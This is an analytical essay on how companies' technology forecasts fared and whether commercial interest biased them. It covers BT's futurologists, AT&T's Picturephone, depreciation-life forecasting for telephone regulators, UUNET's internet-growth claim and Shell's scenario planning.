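The 1995 list is close enough in date and authorship to suggest how much this matters. Cerillion's *Back to the Future* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells software to telephone companies, picks out nine dated predictions and describes what became of them. The table applies two rules to all nine. The strict rule requires the technology to have been in ordinary use by the date given, or simply to have existed in the case of the supercomputer. The generous rule requires only that someone had sold or demonstrated a version of it.

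| Prediction | Date | Position at that date | Strict | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband ISDN and ATM switches in widespread use | 1998 | Some ATM in telephone companies' core networks; broadband ISDN never caught on | Half | Yes |
| Virtual reality in living rooms | 1999 | Nintendo had sold a crude headset, which failed | No | Yes |
| Computers faster than 10 trillion operations a second | 2004 | IBM had built one by 2001 | Yes | Yes |
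| Home information retrieval in natural language | 2005 | The website Ask Jeeves answered typed questions, often badly | No | Yes |
| Many scattered people sharing a virtual space | 2005 | Second Life had opened in 2003, on ordinary screens | Yes | Yes |
| Telephone-quality speech at 2–4 kbit/s | 2008 | Low-rate systems existed, but with much poorer sound | No | No |
| Personal numbering, with one number for all of a person's devices | 2009 | Britain had personal numbers, but few people used them | No | Yes |
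| Speech dialling, with recognition in the exchange | 2011 | Recognition mostly ran in separate applications | No | Arguable |
| Three-dimensional video conferencing | 2023 | One firm had demonstrated it | No | Yes |

The strict rule gives two successes out of nine, or three if the ATM half counts in full. The generous rule gives seven or eight (78% or 89%). BT's figure is believable if BT counted any early version of a technology as a success. A customer who used the list to decide what people would have at home by a given year would have found it wrong most of the time.

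Nine predictions are a small sample, and Cerillion chose them knowing how they had turned out. It also mentions undated successes from the same list, including electronic shopping and distance learning, and failures such as deep underground cities and regular crewed missions to Mars. In 2005, BT could score only the predictions that had already fallen due, and these shorter-range predictions are usually easier. The table's five predictions for 2005 or earlier all pass the generous rule.

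The interview with Cochrane provides a second sample, which the magazine chose before anyone knew the outcomes. It lists seven developments that BT's calendar expected within about five years, or by roughly 2005. Handheld videophones (as mobile phones that could make video calls) and wearable health monitors (such as heart-rate watches) were in ordinary use by then. The first computer to reach a petaflops, or a thousand trillion operations a second, appeared in 2008. Telephone companies began using 100-gigabit channels on optical fibre around 2010, and chips described as 0.01 micron arrived around 2016. Computers that write their own software were not in ordinary use by 2005, and "interactive vehicle highway systems" is too vague to score. Two out of seven is close to the strict result for the 1995 list.

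The date BT's forecasters gave in 1995 for a supercomputer performing ten trillion operations a second was three years too late, and the date they gave around 2000 for a petaflops machine was about three years too early. They may have overcorrected, since Cochrane had told AFCEA that some of the 1995 predictions were coming true early and that this meant technology was speeding up.

Their boldest predictions concerned artificial intelligence. Pearson wrote in 2000 that before 2020 machines would match human intelligence overall and produce most new knowledge, and neither happened. The 2005 timeline placed an AI member of the British Parliament, an AI Nobel laureate and votes for AI entities between 2016 and 2025, and none of these happened. Around 2000, BT's calendar listed computers writing their own software within five years, while the 2005 edition listed them writing most of it between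 2016 and 2025. The later date was a much better guess, but readers who saw only the new edition wouldn't have known about the earlier date. Updating a forecast is good practice, as long as the forecaster still counts the original date as a miss.

### Failures that suited a network operator

Three of the failed forecasts in the 1995 list would have benefited telephone companies. Broadband ISDN was a fast service for speech, data and video that telephone companies would run. It grew out of ISDN, a standard that drew on the Post Office's research into integrated networks. Personal numbering would have given the telephone company the job of finding people on whichever device they were using. Speech dialling in the exchange would have made a voice assistant part of the telephone service. In each case Cochrane and Pearson expected the network operator to provide something that users mostly got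 from the internet, their phones or other companies' software.

BT's interests are a plausible reason, but so is Cochrane and Pearson's experience. People who have spent their careers on telephone networks will naturally look for solutions inside the network. ISDN also had broad support from Europe's other national telephone companies, but they had the same interest as BT. A fair test would compare Cochrane and Pearson's list with one made in 1995 by computer scientists with no ties to a telephone company.

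The commercial explanation fits other predictions poorly. The mistaken forecasts about virtual reality did little to help a telephone company, except perhaps by suggesting that customers would need more bandwidth. Around 2000, Cochrane also predicted that the internet would overtake the telephone network by 2003, a forecast that a company dependent on revenue from calls was unlikely to welcome.

The gap between BT's forecasts and its commercial plans was most visible in fibre to the home. Tech Monitor reported that BT's scientists expected a global broadband fibre network by 2020. They were right about the cables between cities and countries, but much less so about the connections to British homes. In 2015 BT told Ofcom, the telecommunications regulator, that 10 million homes and businesses would have broadband at 300–500 Mbit/s by the end of 2020. In its *Annual Report 2020* (2020), BT still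 expected to take until the mid-to-late 2020s to connect 20 million premises to full fibre, and then only "if the conditions are right". By 2025, BT reported that its full-fibre network reached more than 18 million.

Cochrane, who had left BT by then, called the 2015 plan "very sad and wholly inadequate" in The Register's *Ex-BT boffin Cochrane blasts telco's 'wholly inadequate' broadband vision* (2015). He had been publishing on fibre as the network of the future since the 1980s, and in 1994 he wrote an article called "Copper Mind-Sets" for a BT engineering journal. He kept arguing for faster networks after BT stopped paying him, which suggests that he had believed in them all along.

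## What happened when telephone companies had money riding on a forecast?

BT's futurologists brought their employer publicity, which is hard to value. The money is easier to trace in three American cases. AT&T spent about $500 million on a videophone that it expected millions of people to use. Local telephone companies paid for forecasts that could allow them to charge higher prices if regulators accepted the forecasts. Network companies attracted investors with a claim about internet growth that began as a statement about one firm, UUNET.

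### AT&T's Picturephone

AT&T had a working videophone by the late 1950s and showed it at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That year it opened public Picturephone booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27. In 1970 it launched a version for offices and homes, starting in Pittsburgh. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, one million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. These forecasts had numbers and dates, so they could be proved wrong, unlike the British Post Office's undated forecast for Viewphone.

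A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had only 33 Picturephones. AT&T conceded that there would probably be no general home use until the 1990s, and in 1973 it gave up on selling the service nationally. The only figure for the peak comes from a weak source, an anonymous website called Museum of the Fallen, which gives 453 subscribers in early 1973 and five sets still working in July 1974. It doesn't divide the 453 between Pittsburgh and Chicago, where AT&T also sold the service. The figure may be somewhat wrong, but it is less than half of one per cent of what AT&T expected for 1975.

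AT&T stood to gain if customers believed the forecast, because a Picturephone is useless unless the people you call have one too. Thirty-three sets allow 528 pairs of callers, while 100,000 allow about five billion. This dependence on other users could also explain the size of the error without any bias on AT&T's part. Such products tend to spread widely or hardly at all, so a wrong forecast is likely to be far off.

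A. Michael Noll, an engineer who became a district manager at AT&T, concluded in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that the product failed because most customers had little need to see the person they were calling, and that technology and cost had little to do with it. His dismissal of technology and cost is debatable, because the picture was black and white, about five inches square and badly synchronised with the sound, and each set needed three pairs of wires where a telephone needed one.

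Noll also thought AT&T had misused its market research. The NYU Poly Archives' online exhibit *The PicturePhone* quotes his view that once top managers commit to a product, "market research will be distorted" until only the favourable findings remain. He wrote in the New York Times that AT&T's own research had shown that people didn't want the Picturephone, and that businesses mostly wanted a way to send graphics, which the fax machine later gave them. If he was right, AT&T's published forecast conflicted with some of its own research, which is one of the tests for bias. But Noll was writing about twenty years later, when he knew the product had failed. On his account, the executives may also have believed their forecast, because they may have seen only the favourable findings.

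In *Prospects for video telephony*, Kraut and Fish (1995) replied that Noll overstated the failure. They cited recent trials in which people kept using videophones, and expected people at home to use them mainly for ordinary social calls. Video calls over the internet have since become common, which supports their view of demand, although AT&T's forecast dates were still wrong.

The historian Kenneth Lipartito's *Picturephone and the information age* (2003) focuses less on why the product failed than on what came after it. A blog post about the article, *Picturephones, were they true?* (2003), interprets it as saying that the apparent failure was a precursor of the internet. The NYU Poly Archives exhibit *Illusion of Failure* quotes Lipartito's remark that when a bold project fails, "others continue along the same road". This view has some support, since the 1970 Picturephone could display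 charts from a computer, and by 1971 the aluminium company Alcoa was using it to look up stored information. Lipartito's account helps explain why capable engineers believed in the Picturephone, but AT&T's forecast of subscriber numbers was still wrong by a factor of about 200.

The $500 million is good evidence that AT&T believed its forecast, since a company with private doubts would hardly have spent so much. The forecast could still have been biased, and Noll thought the commitment itself distorted the research. AT&T may also have had less than $500 million of its own money at risk, since it was a regulated monopoly and could expect to recover much of its spending from telephone customers. It also had an honest reason for confidence, because its research arm, Bell Labs, had until then always seen its inventions become successful products, according to the NYU exhibit. A single product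 can't show whether AT&T's forecasts were too optimistic on average.

### Why a telephone company might want its cables to be obsolete

A company that buys a long-lasting asset spreads the cost over the years it expects to use it, and the yearly charge is called depreciation. If a telephone company lays a cable for $1,000 and expects it to last 25 years, it records depreciation of $40 a year. If a forecaster persuades the regulator that fibre will replace the cable after 14 years, the depreciation rises to about $71 a year. A regulator that sets prices to cover costs then has to let the company raise its prices.

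Customers still repay only $1,000, plus a return on the unpaid balance, so the company's main gain is getting its money back sooner. This matters a great deal if competitors are coming, because customers who leave in year 15 won't pay for years 16 to 25. Lawton (1988), in *Telecommunications Modernization*, a report from the state regulators' research institute, writes that regulators "all but guarantee" that shareholders recover sensible investments in useful equipment. In an unregulated firm, the owners and lenders would bear the loss. Lawton also says that telephone companies wanted modern equipment so that they could compete in unregulated markets, and that regulated depreciation was a favourable way to pay for some of it.

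The incentive weakened in 1990, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, began to cap the large local companies' prices instead of setting them from costs. Depreciation was still their largest expense, at 28% of operating costs, and the FCC's *1998 Biennial Regulatory Review* (1999) identified ways it could affect prices. A company that earned less than 10.25% on its investment could raise its prices. FCC staff estimated that the shorter equipment lives the companies wanted could increase depreciation by 50%, which would push all the largest companies except Ameritech below that threshold. Rivals also rented parts of the local networks, and 24 states used the FCC's equipment lives, or similar ones, to set the rents, so shorter lives would have made competing more expensive.

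Commissioner Harold Furchtgott-Roth dissented. He thought the low-earnings rule was the only sensible reason to keep regulating depreciation, and he would have abolished that rule too.

### The S-curve behind the forecasts

The companies' forecasts of obsolescence came from Technology Futures Inc. (TFI), a consultancy in Austin, Texas. A consortium called the Telecommunications Technology Forecasting Group sponsored its studies. TFI's *The Impacts of Competition and Technology on Local Exchange Switching Assets* (2000) lists the members at the time as Bell Canada, BellSouth, Qwest, SBC, Sprint and Verizon. TFI was a commissioned forecaster rather than an in-house foresight unit, and most of its sponsors would benefit if regulators believed its forecasts.

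TFI used the Fisher–Pry model, which assumes that a new technology replaces an old one along an S-shaped curve. Replacement starts slowly, speeds up, and slows again as the last of the old equipment disappears. If f is the new technology's share at time t, the model is:

f / (1 − f) = e^(b(t − t₀))

Here t₀ is the date when the new technology reaches half the total, and b is the speed of replacement. The left-hand side is the ratio of new to old, which grows by the same percentage every year in this model. The forecaster measures the new technology's share over a few years, works out b, and extends the curve. The forecaster then uses the falling share of old equipment to calculate its average remaining life, and from that its depreciation life.

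An early forecast is very sensitive to b. Suppose fibre has replaced 1% of a company's copper lines. If the ratio of fibre to copper doubles every year, fibre will make up half the lines in 6.6 years. If the ratio grows by 50% a year, it will take 11.3 years. With only 1% replaced, a forecaster has little evidence for choosing between the two rates.

Lawton reports that the method is thought to be most accurate when between 10% and 90% of the replacement has happened, and warns regulators not to accept predictions of 99% replacement uncritically. The method leaves out the economics of demand and tends to count what companies buy rather than what customers use. Lawton suggests that telephone companies liked it partly because it could show replacement growing exponentially.

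The replacement of copper lines to homes had barely begun in the 1990s, so TFI also relied on an argument about speed. In *All-fiber networks expected in the local loop by 2015* (1997), Vanston and Hodges assumed that the speed customers needed would double about every two years. They expected 1.5 megabits per second to be the main speed until about 2005, then 6 until 2010 and 24 until 2015. After that, 45 or more would be normal, and copper could carry that only over a very short final stretch. They concluded that the lines between telephone exchanges and customers would be essentially all fibre by 2015.

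### What the regulators decided

Several local companies asked the FCC to adopt TFI's equipment lives. The table compares some of TFI's figures, in years, with those the FCC chose in December 1999 and those BellSouth proposed.

| Equipment | FCC | TFI | BellSouth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground copper cable | 25–30 | 14–20 | 10–14 |
| Buried copper cable | 20–26 | 14–20 | 12–16 |
| Digital circuit equipment | 11–13 | 6–9 | 8–10 |
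| Digital switches | 12–18 | 9–12 | 8–10 |

BellSouth, one of TFI's sponsors, asked for shorter lives than TFI's for both copper cable and switches, so TFI didn't simply give its sponsors the shortest lives they wanted.

The FCC rejected TFI's projected equipment lives because it saw no sign that the predicted wave of replacement had started or was about to. Except for digital switches, companies were retiring equipment no faster than before. They had already depreciated 51% of their equipment's cost, the highest share ever. TFI had acknowledged the uncertainty and had slowed its forecast for one kind of cable between editions of its main study. For digital switches, the FCC agreed that retirements were rising and cut the minimum life from 16 years to 12, lower than the 13 it had originally proposed.

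The companies had a reasonable objection to this reasoning. An S-curve is nearly flat at the start, so it predicts low retirements just before replacement speeds up. A manager at the telephone company GTE similarly said, in an endorsement of Technology Futures Inc.'s *Comparison of Economic Life Techniques*, that past retirements can't show when equipment will reach the end of its life if obsolescence is the cause. The FCC answered that companies could ask for shorter lives once they began retiring equipment faster. That protected customers from paying for replacements that never happened, but if the replacements did happen, the companies would start recovering their money late.

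California's regulator reached a different result. In a case about the rents that competitors paid SBC California, TFI's president, Lawrence Vanston, appeared as the company's witness. He recommended 15 years for copper cable, one year longer than the existing figure, and kept switches at 10. The long-distance companies AT&T and WorldCom argued for the FCC's longer lives. They rented parts of SBC's network, so they had a financial interest as well. (This AT&T had separated from the local telephone companies in 1984.)

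The strongest evidence against Vanston came from Richard Lee, a witness for the Department of Defense and other federal agencies. In 1997 SBC's California company had cut back its plans for a video network of fibre and coaxial cable and turned to DSL, which sends broadband over existing copper telephone lines. Lee argued that DSL had extended the copper's useful life. He also calculated that the FCC's equipment lives had already let the company recover more than it needed for the equipment it was retiring. SBC replied that the FCC's lives were out of date and took too little account of competition and technical change since Congress opened local telephone markets in 1996.

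The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision 04-09-063* (2004) kept SBC's shorter equipment lives. The commission agreed that DSL showed competition can lengthen the life of some equipment, but held that this "does not contradict" Vanston's forecasts of rapid replacement. Companies might sensibly get more use from cables already in the ground, and Vanston had allowed for this by modelling three speeds of replacement. That is a fair defence of his method, though a forecast becomes harder to prove wrong as it allows for more speeds.

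The commission chose the lives SBC used in its reports to investors, so it didn't have to decide whether fibre would arrive on TFI's schedule. A good argument for this choice is that short lives reduce reported profits, so a company that shortened them only to obtain higher prices would look less profitable to its shareholders. Lee answered that accountants prefer to understate profits, so lives in financial reports tend to be too short. The FCC had already declined to say which kind of life was more accurate and had left the choice to the states.

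### How long the copper lasted

The all-fibre network that Technology Futures Inc. (TFI) had forecast for 2015 had not arrived by the end of that year. In December 2015, 25.1 million American homes still had ADSL, the usual form of DSL, down from 27.8 million four years earlier, according to the FCC. USTelecom's *U.S. Broadband Connections by Technology (Mid-2016)* (2018) shows that a year later, telephone-type networks had 27.2 million broadband connections without fibre to the building and 12.0 million with it. TFI had already moved the date by 2015. Its *Transforming the Local Exchange Network* (2009) put completion between 2015 and 2020, in a press release that also called Vanston's forecasting record "legend".

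TFI's definition makes the original forecast less wrong than it looks. In 1997 Vanston and Hodges counted a line as fibre if the fibre came within, for example, 1,000 feet of the customer, even if the last stretch was copper. Some of the 27.2 million connections would count as successes by that definition. But readers of the headline probably expected more fibre than that, and copper is not obsolete if it still carries broadband over the last 1,000 feet.

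The outcome is stronger evidence against TFI's replacement date than against its estimates of equipment lives. A cable can lose most of its value while it is still in the ground, and TFI's estimates also allowed for customers leaving for mobile phones and cable television companies. If half of a cable's customers leave, the company may not earn back the cable's cost even though the other half still use it.

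TFI's forecasts changed again when its sponsors' investments did. In January 2008, Vanston and Hodges raised their recommended life for new fibre from 15–20 years to 20–25 in *Depreciation Lives for New Fiber Optic Cable in the Local Exchange Network*. Two of the sponsors, Verizon and AT&T (formerly SBC, which had bought its old opponent AT&T and taken its name), were then building large fibre networks, and a longer life would make these look more profitable. TFI had a sound technical reason for the change, since nothing was in sight to replace the new fibre. Its other argument, that the companies were investing in full knowledge of the competition, was weaker because it treated the sponsors' confidence as evidence of how long the cable would be worth having.

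TFI's forecast of copper's replacement erred in its sponsors' favour, but nothing in the rulings shows that TFI doubted it. The companies didn't need to pressure anyone as long as they kept paying a consultant who already believed that fibre would come quickly.

### UUNET and the doubling internet

UUNET, which WorldCom owned, ran one of the largest networks carrying internet traffic between cities. In the late 1990s its chief executive, John Sidgmore, and its chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, said the network was doubling every 100 days. The press, investors and officials came to believe that all internet traffic was growing at this rate.

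A quantity that doubles every 100 days grows by a factor of about 12.5 in a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratories, found that traffic on the main American networks had only roughly doubled each year since 1997.

| Rate of growth | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 100 days | 12.5 times | About 2,000 times |
| Doubling every year | 2 times | 8 times |

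A company that built for the faster rate would after three years have about 250 times the capacity it needed.

Anyone could have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* did so for a version in which traffic doubled every three months. The American internet carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years of such growth would have multiplied this by almost 17 million, enough to give each of 500 million users a continuous 1.5 megabits per second. Most users had modems limited to 28 kilobits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

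The claim had some basis, because traffic had grown this fast for a short time in 1995 and 1996. Odlyzko's estimate was loose. He used "doubling" to mean growth of anywhere from 70% to 150% a year, and most networks kept their figures secret. He also worked for a competitor of WorldCom. But J.P. Morgan and McKinsey reached a similar figure, partly by using his work, and even the highest estimate he cites, from the consultancy RHK, was only about 200% a year.

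In an email to a network operators' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) explained that for most of the period from 1997 to 2001, UUNET's executives were talking about the growth of their own network's capacity rather than traffic. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic. On the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, capacity grew by 165% a year between 1996 and 2001, while traffic grew by 88%. UUNET was also taking market share from other firms, so its growth overstated the industry's. Sidgmore said fairly explicitly at a conference in 1998 that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly.

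At the same conference Bob Lucky, another industry insider, asked Sidgmore about traffic growth. Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed. Odlyzko calls it a mystery that people could confuse the two. They may have done so partly because the short version of the claim, "doubling every 100 days", omits what is doubling.

Network companies gained the most from the mistake. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and that the supply of fibre therefore couldn't meet demand within the next few years. Such a shortage would have meant high prices and profits for Level 3. Odlyzko thinks the belief surely helped inflate the share prices of optical networking companies. But Reed Hundt, a former FCC chairman, also repeated the claim about data traffic, so the belief wasn't limited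 to people with a network to sell.

People still dispute whether UUNET misled anyone on purpose. Jessica Yu, who took part in the mailing-list discussion, remembered the statement as a description of UUNET's traffic based on real measurements, and thought it unfair to accuse people of deceit because a short burst of growth hadn't lasted. Another participant called it "marketing talk". In a later paper on the bubble, Odlyzko blamed gullibility above all. *Faith, Figures and Phantoms* (2010), a review of that paper, describes some of the people involved as sincere and charismatic but often very wrong. UUNET had little to gain from correcting a mistake that made its market look bigger. Sidgmore mentioned the slower growth elsewhere, but journalists and investors repeated only the 100-day figure.

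## What were Shell's scenarios for?

Unlike the telephone companies, which wanted people to believe their forecasts, the oil company Shell insists that the scenarios it publishes are stories about the future, not forecasts. Its planners finished their first formal set in 1971, and Wilkinson and Kupers count 34 rounds of global and long-term energy scenarios and updates by 2013. People who worked on the scenarios mostly describe them as training for managers. The historian Jenny Andersson, who read the planners' papers, argues that the scenarios also pictured a future in which oil companies kept their place.

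### Training managers to notice change

In 1965 Shell started using a computer system called the Unified Planning Machinery to forecast its cash flow. Its forecasts covered only six years, were often wrong, and couldn't help with commitments that ran longer. Shell shut the system down in the early 1970s. By then Ted Newland, a company veteran whom Shell had told to think about the future, was working on an alternative with Pierre Wack, an economist from Shell's French company.

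Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often reasonably accurate. They worked well enough in the stable 1950s and 1960s for managers to trust them, and then some failed badly in the 1970s, when managers most needed a warning.

Wack separated events that were already on their way from those that were still uncertain. He explained this with the Ganges in a talk that Fosbrook quotes. Once heavy monsoon rain has fallen on the upper basin, a flood will certainly reach the foothills within two days and the cities downstream some days later. In the oil business, the equivalent of the rain was the position of the producing countries. Saudi Arabia and Iran were earning more than their economies could absorb, which gave them a reason to leave oil in the ground. Wack treated some economic disruption as certain, and the scenarios explored the different ways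 the world might react to it.

According to Wilkinson and Kupers, a scenario only has to be plausible. Because it is just a story, managers can discuss an unwelcome future without contradicting the chief executive. One member of Shell's scenario team recalled that when colleagues congratulated the planners on the high oil prices of 1973, they replied, "We're not forecasters. We're your 'personal trainers.'" To find out what managers already assumed, one head of the team spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews, each lasting three or four hours. The team found that managers who received three scenarios tended to pick the middle one as a best guess, so from 1989 it usually wrote two.

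Michael Jefferson joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974 and worked on the scenarios for five years. *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (Jefferson, 2022) gives examples of this training at work. In 1975 Shell's chemicals planners saw signs of recovery and considered a major expansion, but Jefferson persuaded them that their customers were only rebuilding stocks. In 1981 senior managers wanted a case for expanding the refineries, and he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to argue successfully against it. These are a participant's memories, and they flatter him, but a unit that existed only to supply encouraging futures would probably not have talked managers out of investments.

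### A future with room for oil companies

Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, starts from what the oil companies feared. The oil-exporting countries had formed OPEC in 1960 and were demanding control of their oil and a price that reflected its limited supply. In 1972 *The Limits to Growth*, a report for the Club of Rome, used computer models to argue that a finite planet could not support endless growth. Two years later the United Nations General Assembly adopted a New International Economic Order, which backed poorer countries' claims to their own resources. Britain's Labour Party was considering nationalising the oil industry. All these plans would have restricted companies like Shell.

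In Andersson's account, scenarios let Shell answer the idea of limits with a story about overcoming them. Successive sets of scenarios contrasted a prosperous world led by markets and multinational companies with a declining one run by governments. According to one description Andersson quotes, the scenarios' role was to create "an inner image of future success for the corporation".

Some of the papers are about changing the minds of people outside Shell. In 1971 Shell's Dutch planners wrote that the company would benefit if people stopped rejecting growth and took a "constructive and reasonable attitude" instead. A 1979 paper on large industrial projects advised managers to involve local people in planning, partly to calm their protests, even if this might look "manipulative". Neither paper is easy to describe as training in how to notice change.

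Andersson's evidence comes from a collection that former Shell planners gave to Oxford University, and it has gaps. Many of the documents have no author or date. The collection contains almost nothing about the climatic effects of burning oil, and it doesn't include Shell's confidential 1988 report on the greenhouse effect. Andersson therefore doesn't claim that Shell used scenarios to cast doubt on climate science.

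The two accounts are mostly compatible. A manager could learn from a scenario to take OPEC seriously and also be persuaded by it that oil companies ought to lead the world economy. The accounts conflict over whether the scenarios favored a particular future. Wilkinson and Kupers say that Shell generally avoided preferring one scenario to another, and that managers learn little from a good future paired with a bad one.

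### From the Belle Epoque to the Next Wave

The earliest pair supports Andersson. In 1967 Wack and Newland took part in an exercise at Herman Kahn's Hudson Institute that looked ahead to the year 2000, partly to test whether growth could go on forever. The institute circulated the results widely among managers and planners, and Shell's planners wrote their own version for the company.

Shell called Kahn's standard world the "Belle Epoque". It assumed that there would be no general shortage of raw materials, that poorer countries would be frustrated but powerless, and that multinationals would dominate trade and industry by the end of the century. In the "World of Internal Contradictions", governments in both producing and consuming countries took control, supplies tightened, and the big oil companies declined as the coal companies had before them. In Andersson's account, neither scenario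 described a prosperous world in which oil companies mattered less. Shell's managers concluded that they needed to cultivate relationships with governments more carefully.

According to Andersson, the planners began the "Rapids" scenarios in 1971. They chose the name to compare the oil business to a boat leaving calm water. They assumed that easy growth was over because OPEC, Western governments and environmentalists were all turning to conservation, and they asked how the industry could regain its confidence. They also studied the divisions within OPEC and concluded that Africa was more promising than the Middle East for finding oil.

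Wack presented this work to Shell's directors and to its companies in Europe and Asia. Sir David Barran, one of Shell's chairmen, discussed some of the early scenarios with the British prime minister, Edward Heath, in late 1971, and Wack later presented scenarios to Heath and to the US State Department. In March 1975 Jefferson and a colleague visited the Federal Energy Agency in Washington, which gathered an audience of nearly 250 people within about four hours. Andersson thinks Shell wanted to alert governments to the threat from OPEC. Shell certainly wanted their help, but governments also had good reason to want the warning.

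In 1984 the planners contrasted two scenarios, "Next Wave" and "Divided World". Next Wave assumed that innovation and new values would start another long expansion, and that physical limits would not hold it back. By this time Shell saw OPEC as a possible partner. The planners hoped to write scenarios with senior managers from the Gulf states and their national oil companies, so that these managers would come to accept a shared interest in a growing market.

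Andersson's contrast between good markets and bad governments describes Shell's scenarios up to the mid-1980s better than it describes later ones. In "Sustainable World", from 1989, the world economy did well but the energy business grew little. In 2013 Shell's planners gave governments the larger role in the scenario with milder climate change, and markets the larger role in the scenario with more severe climate change.

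### Did Shell foresee the 1973 oil shock?

In October 1973 Arab producers stopped selling oil to countries that had supported Israel in the Yom Kippur War, and the price rose from around $2.50 a barrel to $11. Shell's anniversary booklet, *40 Years of Shell Scenarios*, claims that the crisis shocked the world economy but not Shell, and that the scenarios brought gains "running into the billions of dollars". The story is still popular, and Polytechnique Insights repeats it in the title *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*.

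Jefferson kept copies of the scenario books, so it is possible to compare the claim with what the planners wrote.

| Date | Document or event | Oil price or supply |
|---|---|---|
| January 1971 | Study using probabilities | No higher than $2.75 by 1975, or $3.50 by 1985 |
| January 1973 | Six scenarios | Up to $6.15 in the highest; a sudden break in price and supply before 1980 in three |
| May 1973 | Single scenario on the world economy | A threat to industrialised countries, based on an "extreme assumption" |
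| October 1973 onwards | What happened | From about $2.50 to $11 |

Over the two years to January 1973, the planners worked out that the oil price would rise suddenly, identified a period that included the right year, and recognized that the producing countries could cause it. But the price rose by about $8.50, while the highest of their six scenarios allowed for an increase of about $3.65. Managers also had no probabilities to help them choose which scenario to prepare for.

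According to Jefferson, a colleague coined the name "the Rapids" for a scenario book of October 1974, which also introduced the World of Internal Contradictions and "A New Belle Epoque". That was a year after the oil shock, when expecting turbulence required no foresight. Andersson traces both worlds to 1967 and the Rapids to 1971. They may both be right if the team returned to old ideas in 1974, but anyone who cites the Rapids as a prediction needs a document from before October 1973.

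Jefferson isn't a neutral witness. He says he told Barran before the shock to expect $10 to $12, and he complains that Wack and Newland were "incorrigible optimists" who ignored his later hunch that Iranians would overthrow the Shah. But the prices in the table come from dated books, not from his memory. Wilkinson and Kupers, who admire the scenarios, also found "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating events better than other companies did. In a 1967 study, BP foresaw OPEC restricting supply.

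The billions are harder to check, because nobody knows what Shell would have done without the scenarios. Shell attributes the money to selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them. The scenarios also contributed to an expensive mistake, which should partly count against any gains credited to them. The 1971 work suggested that higher oil prices would favour coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which had a new type of reactor. It sold its stake in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Jimmy Davidson, Shell's head of planning in 1973, recalled that the scenario team's work had "resulted directly" in the coal and nuclear investments.

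Shell's managing directors had already talked through a crisis like the one that came, which may have helped them react faster.

### How Wack became famous

Shell's staff at first presented scenarios as a sensible way of dealing with uncertainty about oil, not as the work of a visionary. Fosbrook examines two early articles that describe scenarios this way without mentioning Wack, one by two of the company's energy economists in 1979 and one by a managing director, André Bénard, in 1980.

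Wack's reputation grew after the *Harvard Business Review* published two of his articles in 1985. Napier Collyns, a member of the scenario team who also worked in public relations for Shell in New York, had arranged their publication. Collyns then recommended Wack to Harriet Rubin, an editor starting a line of business books called Currency. Rubin commissioned a journalist, Art Kleiner, who in 1989 portrayed Wack as a corporate heretic whose spiritual teachers had taught him to see what others missed. Wack had studied with a guru in India, but he denied that there was anything mystical about his search for "remarkable people", by which he meant acute observers.

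Kleiner later ghostwrote books for two other former Shell planners, Peter Schwartz and Arie de Geus. He also ghostwrote Peter Senge's bestseller *The Fifth Discipline*, which presented Shell as a model. A manager who read all three books would have seen three authors agree about Shell's scenarios, without knowing that the same journalist had worked on each.

Collyns and Schwartz also helped found the Global Business Network, a Californian consultancy that sold Shell's scenario method to large companies. Fosbrook dates its founding to 1987, while Andersson dates it to 1988 and includes Wack among the founders. Kleiner was a member. The story of 1973 was the network's best advertisement. Fosbrook considers the network part of the "thought leadership" business, in which publishers and consultants sell business ideas on the reputation of the people who have them.

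The network's own scenarios suited the multinationals that paid for its advice. By the mid-1990s, according to Andersson, it was arguing that nation states would wither while corporations provided cultural leadership and shaped politics for the common good. The people giving this advice may well have believed it, since dislike of limits and of government was common in their Californian circles. The network profited heavily from the technology boom but didn't foresee the crash of 2000.

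Shell's scenarios may still have been useful, but this does point to a selection effect. Several large companies tried scenarios around 1970, and people remember the one that happened to have a crisis scenario on file when a crisis came. General Electric was another early user, and Fosbrook notes that it lost a good deal of market share in the 1980s.

### The published energy scenarios

Shell has released shorter, public versions of its global scenarios since 1992, after its own managers have had time to profit from them. Since 2008 the main sets on energy have been these:

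| Year | Scenarios | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Scramble; Blueprints | Countries rush to secure energy; coalitions act early on demand and emissions |
| 2013 | Mountains; Oceans | Strong governments promote gas and carbon capture; markets lead and fossil fuels dominate until mid-century |
| 2018 | Sky | The world meets the Paris climate goals by 2070 |
| 2021 | Waves; Islands; Sky 1.5 | Two worlds with no desired outcome; a faster version of Sky |
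| 2023 | Archipelagos; Sky 2050 | Countries put their own security first; the world reaches net zero emissions by 2050 |
| 2025 | Surge; Archipelagos; Horizon | AI speeds up economic growth; countries put their own interests first; the world reaches net zero by 2050 |

Shell's 2025 scenarios are subtitled *Energy and Artificial Intelligence*. In the Surge scenario, AI makes economies more productive, and faster growth increases the demand for energy. Shell would benefit from selling that energy, so Surge is worth comparing with estimates from people who don't sell any. But AI isn't Shell's own technology, so Shell has no special knowledge of how fast it will improve, and less reason than an AI lab to exaggerate that pace.

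The futures Shell leaves out can matter as much as those it publishes. Neither of its 2013 scenarios, Mountains and Oceans, kept global warming below 2°C, the limit governments had agreed to aim for. Mountains missed it despite a large expansion of renewable energy and carbon capture, and Oceans led to dramatic climate change. A reader choosing between them might have concluded that the goal was out of reach. Shell partly addressed this omission with a 2016 supplement on how the world could reach net zero emissions, and then with the Sky scenario.

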